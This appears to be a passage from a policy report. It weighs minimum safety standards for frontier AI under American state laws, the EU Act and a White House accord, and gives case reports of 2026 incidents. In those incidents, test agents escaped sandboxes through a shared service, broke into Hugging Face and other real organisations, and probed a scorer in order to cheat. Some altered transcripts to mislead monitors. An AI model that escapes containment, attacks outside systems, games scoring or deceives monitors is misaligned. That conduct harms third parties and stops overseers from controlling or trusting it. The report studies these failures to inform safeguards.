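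The deleted provisions would have set a real minimum standard, but they would have been a weak backstop because they relied on someone assessing whether a model creates an unreasonable risk. A developer whose evaluation was mistaken would sincerely conclude that the model didn't. The prohibition would have worked more like liability than like a secure storage requirement, since it would have mattered mainly afterwards, in court, where a judge could have asked whether the developer's conclusion had been reasonable.

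The amendment also narrowed what developers must report. Under the 2025 bill, they would have had to report the theft or escape of model weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, as in California, they must report unauthorised access to the weights only if it results in death or injury. A theft discovered before anyone used the model would therefore usually go unreported, although reports of such near misses would help a regulator judge how often safeguards and evaluations fail.

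Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that enforcement starts in January 2027. California caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies these laws cover, which bring in $500 million a year. A developer that could save $100 million by dropping a promised safeguard would need a reason besides the penalty to keep it, such as its reputation or the prospect of lawsuits after an accident.

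### What an auditor can check

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, added an annual audit. California's expert working group and the original New York bill had proposed third-party audits, but neither state's final law requires them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in January 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

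The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's engrossed text from before final passage, has sensible protections for the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. This addresses part of the access problem that Charnock and colleagues found among outside evaluators, though the developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

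The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law, including whether it follows its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. In the example of the two developers, an auditor would record a deviation at A and none at B. The audit makes broken promises easier to detect, which gives A another reason to promise less.

An audit could catch a kind of failure that no capability evaluation would. A company may describe excellent safeguards but leave them half built because its engineers are busy with the next release. An auditor can discover this by asking to see the access logs. The audit therefore serves as a check on required safeguards, and it would be much more valuable if the state also specified what those safeguards must be.

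### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the other three measures.

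The accord commits companies to making sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This applies to every model, whatever its evaluation showed, but the accord gives no method for achieving it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and work out standards. Two auditors could therefore examine similar controls, apply different standards and reach opposite conclusions.

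The document is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president described the approach as corporate "self-policing". A company that ignored it would break a public promise but not the law. The promise may still have some value, because an independent board committee that received an alarming audit would struggle to claim later that it had not been warned.

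| Regime | Protection required whatever the evaluation finds | Who sets the level | Can a government enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code | Cybersecurity for the model, with exemptions and staging | The Act requires an "adequate" level; the code lists measures | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Only what the developer's own framework promises | The developer | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Only what the developer's own framework promises | The developer | Yes, from January 2027 |
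| Illinois SB 315 | Only what the developer's own framework promises, with an annual audit | The developer | Yes, mostly from January 2028 |
| White House accord | Monitoring and controls against unintended hacking | The companies | No |

### Should governments fix minimums now?

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in July 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that no law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI, and argues that laws should. The claim is right about the three state laws. It is too strong if it includes Europe, where the AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, although its code of practice lets them define how much risk is acceptable.

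As its main evidence, ARI says that over two years each of the three leading developers retreated from its own voluntary safety commitments or worked around them, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI also objects to how the federal government filled the gap. In June 2026, federal officials in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Developers could not look up the requirements for permission, and a later official could decide a similar case differently.

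ARI therefore wants mandatory standards that the government sets and enforces, tests before release, independent checks, and a defined procedure for stopping a dangerous deployment. There is no independent market in AI assurance yet, so ARI would have the government do the checking at first. The lack of such a market is also a practical problem for Illinois, whose developers will need competent auditors by 2028. ARI also opposes treating compliance as protection against lawsuits, so liability would still give developers a reason to exceed the minimum standards, as in Shavell's model.

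Much of ARI's proposal still depends on the primary test, because its third condition requires a developer to add adequate safeguards only if testing finds dangerous capabilities. To have a backstop as well, a legislature would need to add an unconditional requirement, such as secure storage of the weights for every covered model. ARI's call for audits of developers' general safety practices could include such a requirement, but it doesn't specify one.

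One argument against fixing minimum safeguards now is that little is known about which ones work. The European code itself acknowledges that finding the most effective methods is an evolving challenge. A legislature writing detailed rules in early 2025 would probably have concentrated on chatbots that help with biological weapons. By the summer of 2026 the urgent problem was AI agents that break into computer systems, which a filter for questions about biological viruses does not prevent. An ineffective rule wastes money, and it can also do harm if it takes engineers away from the new problem to document their work on the old one.

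Compliance takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, because an audit or a security team costs roughly the same whatever a company's size. If the two together cost $5 million a year, a company that earns $500 million spends 1% of its revenue on them, while one that earns $50 billion spends 0.01%. A strict minimum could therefore protect leading companies from new competitors, which may be a reason to be wary when those companies propose one. The state laws avoid most of this problem with their revenue threshold. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which would require more legislation.

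Having several regulators also complicates compliance. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. A single federal rule would be simpler, but the accord cannot replace the state rules because it creates no duty that companies could meet instead.

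These objections are much stronger against some minimums than others. A required score on a biology benchmark could be obsolete within a year, but encrypting the weights and limiting who can copy them will still be useful if the next danger is one nobody has thought of. The European method of stating an objective, listing a default measure and accepting an equivalent also makes a rule less likely to become outdated, but it leads to arguments about what counts as equivalent. If a government wants to set only one minimum early, security of the weights is the best candidate, and the EU's experience with it should be available before most of the American duties begin.

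### When a test cannot rule out danger

Developers have sometimes applied stronger safeguards than any law required when their tests were inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter tier of protections, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, and it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The protections included classifiers that block conversations about making such weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed in the lower tier because Anthropic could still rule out the danger.

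OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it applied the "High" label for cybersecurity for the first time, to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution rather than because a test had shown that the model had reached that level.

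The phrase "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof from showing danger to excluding it. A model with unclear test results can then be released only with safeguards, whereas a rule that required safeguards only once tests showed danger would allow its release without them. The randomised biology trial by Hong and colleagues, whose results were compatible with models doubling a novice's chances of success or slightly reducing them, would lead to opposite decisions under the two rules.

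How sure should a developer be before it leaves a safeguard out? In the earlier worked example, the safeguard brought a net gain of 28 on a dangerous system and a net loss of 1.4 on a sound one. If *p* is the probability that a particular system is dangerous, the safeguard is worthwhile when

*p* × 28 > (1 − *p*) × 1.4

which is true whenever *p* is above about 4.8%. A developer that is 90% sure its model is safe should still apply it. Demanding proof of danger makes sense only for a safeguard that costs nearly as much as the harm it would prevent.

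A precautionary rule, which requires safeguards when test results are uncertain, also gives developers more reason to test well. A developer who wants to avoid safeguards has to pay for a better evaluation, whereas without the rule it would benefit from a short, vague one. It may instead pay for a more *reassuring* evaluation, much as the German banks' risk models drifted towards low estimates after their supervisors had approved them.

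The rule makes the test harder to pass, but it still doesn't set a minimum standard that applies whatever the result. If evaluators confidently but wrongly rule out a danger, the model won't get the safeguards. This difference may matter less in practice as models improve. Once a company can't rule out a danger for one model, it will seldom be able to do so for a more capable successor, so each new flagship model gets the safeguards by default. The safeguards are then close to a minimum standard for the company's best models, although smaller models still depend on the test.

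The same difficulty arises at the next level up, where the safeguards are more expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical", the company's highest level, in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reported that after more evaluations the company believed the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the version for general release refuses advanced requests of this kind.

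Astra's developer began tightening its controls before it had the evidence, and that caution turned out to be justified. One case doesn't show how often that happens. Nobody has published a comparable follow-up for ChatGPT agent that would show whether its safeguards were necessary or the result of a false fail.

By November, OpenAI was describing its safeguards as layers that apply at different stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests them for misaligned goals and monitors them during internal use, and adds protections against misuse for public products. The sandbox is the closest of these to a backstop, because a model under development has to be contained before anyone has finished evaluating it. It works only if its isolation holds, and that isolation failed in several incidents in 2026.

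### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards use computing power and block some harmless requests. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifiers it developed for ASL-3 cut the success rate of a large set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. With the classifiers, the model refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and took 23.7% more computation to run. A year later the company reported a new version with a refusal rate of 0.05% and a computing overhead of about 1%.

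On a service with 100 million requests a day, the first version would have blocked about 380,000 and the second about 50,000. Almost all of the blocked requests would be harmless, because very few people ask how to make a weapon. The new design saves computation by running a simple check on every conversation and a more compute-intensive check only on the suspicious ones.

As a safeguard gets cheaper, it becomes worth applying to models that are less likely to be dangerous. If the safeguard in the worked example cost 1 unit instead of 2, it would gain 29 units on a dangerous system and lose 0.4 on a sound one, so it would be worthwhile if the probability of danger was above about 1.4%. A regulator that rejected a safeguard as too expensive in 2025 might have to reconsider it a year later. This is a good reason for a minimum standard to set an objective rather than require a particular technique,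 since companies can then benefit from finding a cheaper technique.

The new monitoring that OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face has a much higher computing overhead, about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This is not comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because a classifier for weapons questions looks for a narrow range of subjects in a conversation, while a monitor for agents has to follow long sequences of actions, most of them ordinary programming, and decide whether any of them amounts to an attack. The overhead may fall, as it did for the weapons classifiers, but at 20%, a developer that spends $1 billion a year on the computing being monitored pays about $200 million for the monitoring, which is far more than the fines in the state laws.

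A percentage overhead has one advantage over an audit, though, because it grows with a company's use of its models and so doesn't burden small developers more heavily than large ones.

Some safeguards disadvantage people outside the company. Limits on cyber functions, for example, keep a powerful tool from honest security staff as well as criminals. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, from November 2026, shows how useful the tool can be to defenders. OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. The model also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI has sent 304 critical Linux findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed fixes.

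These are the company's own figures, and they also explain why it restricted the model, since criminals would value the same 588 flaws. As a compromise, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber first to a small group of vetted customers and then to everyone approved for its most advanced security programme. A hospital's lone network administrator is unlikely to be in either group. If refusals stop 1,000 defenders for every attacker, the restriction may still be right, because one successful attack can do great damage, but the decision should account for those defenders. Refusal rates leave out defenders who have stopped asking because they know the model will refuse.

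### Floors that companies can move

A company can weaken safety standards that it sets for itself. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, the company publishes roadmaps of its planned safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

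Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its influence on research and regulation. The argument has some force. When Anthropic first made its promise in 2023, it could hope that rivals or governments would adopt similar rules, but by 2026 no government had required anyone to pause.

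Critics reply that the pledge was meant for exactly this situation. A promise to stop is easy to keep when the safeguards are ready and competitors are far behind, but it protects the public only when stopping would hurt the company. ARI treats such retreats as proof that developers can't be the only ones writing the rules that bind them. Breaches of the new policy are also harder to detect, because outsiders could see whether Anthropic had paused, but Anthropic itself largely judges whether it has a "significant" lead.

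The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Constantin reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

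There is an economic argument for the clause. A safeguard prevents less harm, and so is worth less, if an attacker can use somebody else's model instead. If OpenAI's safeguard costs 2 units and would normally prevent 30 units of harm, it is well worth having. But if a rival offers an equally capable model without protection and 95% of the harm would happen anyway, the safeguard prevents only 1.5 units, which is less than it costs. The European exemption for models no better than a free one follows the same reasoning.

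But that reasoning applies only to misuse. A rival's carelessness gives criminals another model to use, but it doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break into a stranger's computer. The monitoring that uses 20% of computation is mainly aimed at this second danger, and its value doesn't depend on what competitors do. The clause would be easier to defend if it covered only safeguards against misuse.

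It could also lead several companies to lower their standards in turn. Suppose three developers each promise to stay somewhat safer than the least careful developer. If a fourth releases a model without safeguards, all three may relax theirs without breaking their promises. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players also tended to follow a rival's unsafe move. A legal minimum would prevent this if it also covered the fourth developer, which might be in another country or too small to meet the revenue threshold.

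The state laws don't set that minimum. If Anthropic's pledge had been part of its framework under California law, the company could still have changed it, as long as it published and explained the change within 30 days.

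## Case reports: the test escapes of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into real organisations during similar tests. In both cases the harm came from capability evaluations, the developers' primary test, so a safeguard that starts only when an evaluation finds a danger would have started too late.

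### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI ran it without the filters that protect its public products, to learn what the models could do without them. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared a service for installing software that was connected to the internet.

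OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe several missed warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on the shared service, and some reached the internet through it. An internal team saw signs of both. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI didn't notice until an alert about its own network on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

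About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use didn't allow a break-in. They soon worked out the hidden strings by a shortcut, but their messages show they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had got the strings, so the attack gained them nothing.

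A rule against direct internet access would have changed nothing here, because the sandboxes already complied with it. A rule against any route to the internet, direct or indirect, would have forced OpenAI to disconnect the shared service, closing the routes that the agents used. It is uncertain whether they would have found another. They were persistent, and on 19 July some of them gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

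OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. When the company later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay may have been an easy test, since OpenAI had studied this incident while improving its monitors. It also shows only that staff would have received an alert. They had received one in June and let the run continue, so a minimum standard for monitoring would also have needed a rule about stopping. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't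 establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which a model had broken into real systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

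In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. A second search found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

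Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is easier to accept than a similar claim about Hugging Face, because here the models used an open connection and didn't have to break out of anything. But both companies thought they already had isolation, so a written requirement for it would not have corrected their mistake. A duty to check the connection before every run would very probably have exposed it.

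At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated the real internet as part of the exercise. It later withdrew this account. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A minimum standard for test environments therefore can't rely on the model to notice that it has left the test.

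Some monitors have a similar weakness. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. This is another example of shared errors. METR found a cruder way of misleading monitors at OpenAI, where agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so that one command appeared to be another. A monitor that also watches network traffic from outside the sandbox has evidence that the model didn't write.

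### A second escape at OpenAI

On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get around the network isolation and gain limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. In July, the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them.

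OpenAI had tightened its isolation after July, so a minimum was in place and failed. Monitoring then limited the time the model had. Whether this prevented any harm is conjecture, because nobody knows what the model would have done with 11 days. Still, the incident supports requiring both isolation and monitoring, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

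The company has also built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own.

### Reruns and missing cases

AI developers can come close to replaying an incident from the moment before it began, which plane crash investigators can't do, and this makes their case reports more informative than most. When Anthropic reran the internal research model that had stopped its attack, the model continued the attack on most attempts. It may have stopped the first time by luck, and someone who read only that transcript would have judged the model too favourably.

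In a related experiment, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym with the standard instructions and software of its public product added. Their tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. This suggests that fairly ordinary safeguards might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the experiment can't recreate 1,200 agents influencing one another over several days.

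Such reruns help show what would have happened otherwise, but they don't show how often isolation worked without anyone noticing. The rate of bad runs, six in 141,006 or about one in 23,500, isn't the failure rate of a sandbox, because many of the other runs may have had no open connection, and in others the model may have solved its task without looking for one. To measure the value of isolation, a researcher would need to know how many models tried to get out and failed, which developers rarely publish.

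An absence of reported incidents is also weak evidence. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, and the company said it had found no others as serious only after scanning about 481 million transcripts. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) reported no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but it didn't say whether this was due to good isolation, cautious models or luck. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned in the summer that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. But according to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

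Most of the evidence also comes from the companies whose safeguards failed. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of the attack. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings, so the account of the June alert, which matters most for judging a stop rule, comes from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it was aware while drafting the report that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers examine or review the worst ones.

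### A minimum that applies before the first result

Many of the rules for frontier models begin when a model crosses a capability threshold or goes on sale, but a test environment has to be isolated from the start of the first run. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that begins at sale would not have applied to it. A capability threshold is also a poor trigger, because developers run hacking evaluations to find out how capable a model is.

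A large security effort can still miss evaluations. From April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

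Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to minimum practices. By default, the test runs in a sandbox without internet access, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation. The model first tries to escape the sandbox under close supervision. The tester confirms that every task is solvable, tells the model which systems are out of bounds, and runs a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes out of bounds.

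Most of these requirements are ordinary safeguards. The requirement for solvable tasks is less obvious, but it addresses a cause of the Hugging Face attack. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In an experiment on a related flaw, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's production models didn't misbehave to the same degree.

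OpenAI now puts high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, so a fault in one doesn't open a route to the internet. It also requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring rule depends on someone judging the model's ability correctly. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of an older model, which is a reason to set such a threshold low.

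In late September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that include safety cases. It called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. By November it had added safety cases to its own development process and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

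A safety case for training usefully moves the primary test earlier, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped from in July. A safety case written in June would probably have cited those tests, and a reviewer might well have accepted it. The minimum isolation and monitoring should therefore apply even when the safety case is convincing. In its guidelines, OpenAI also suggests storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would make the monitoring and any later investigation more reliable.

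In September, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt national requirements on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting for the most advanced systems, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The company described these requirements as "capability-based". If that means they apply only after an evaluation has measured a model's ability, they would not cover the first evaluation.

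### The cost of stopping

The incidents interrupted a great deal of work.

| Developer | What it paused | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after the September escape | 11 days |
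| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | From 23 July until some time in August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |

OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" without giving a sum.

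These burdens come mostly from adding safeguards late. If OpenAI had required indirect isolation and live monitoring from the start, it would have paid for the engineering and monitoring but might have avoided much of the disruption. How much is uncertain, because OpenAI also attributes its August pause to early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking ability. The release of GPT-6.1 Astra might have been late even with perfect sandboxes.

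The halt to outside evaluations left Anthropic's unreleased models without independent tests of their hacking ability for several weeks. A regulator that suspended all such tests after every incident would protect the public from accidents during testing, but would weaken the primary safety test. Suspending only the test environments that shared the fault would do less damage.

### Isolation and realism

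Strict isolation can also lead evaluators to underestimate an agent. A real attacker's agent can look up documentation, download tools and probe live services. Without that access, an agent may fail at a task it could do outside the test. OpenAI's shared service existed because many tasks require a model to install software.

In the earlier example, each dangerous system that passed the test did a net 40 units of harm. Suppose isolation raised the pass rate among the 20 dangerous systems from 30% to 35%. One more would reach the market, so isolation would have to prevent at least 40 units of harm during testing to be worthwhile.

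The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test without the usual cyber safeguards, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute found no real-world harm from those actions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. A strict ban on internet access would have prevented them, but also kept the institute from learning how the model behaves online.

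Simulations are an imperfect substitute. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might persuade themselves that it was also a simulation, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

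But internet access doesn't always make a test more accurate. Once the ExploitGym agents were online, they found code that let them work out the answers without solving the tasks. If OpenAI hadn't noticed, it could have mistaken cheating for hacking skill. When a model can look up a test's answers, isolation protects the accuracy of the results as well as the public.

For the remaining tests, a regulator could keep isolation as the default and allow exceptions. Anthropic already does this with outside evaluators who need the internet, deciding case by case whether it can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model goes beyond its permitted targets. Such an exception replaces isolation with monitoring, so the evaluator should first show in a sealed environment that the monitor can stop a model that is trying to get past it.
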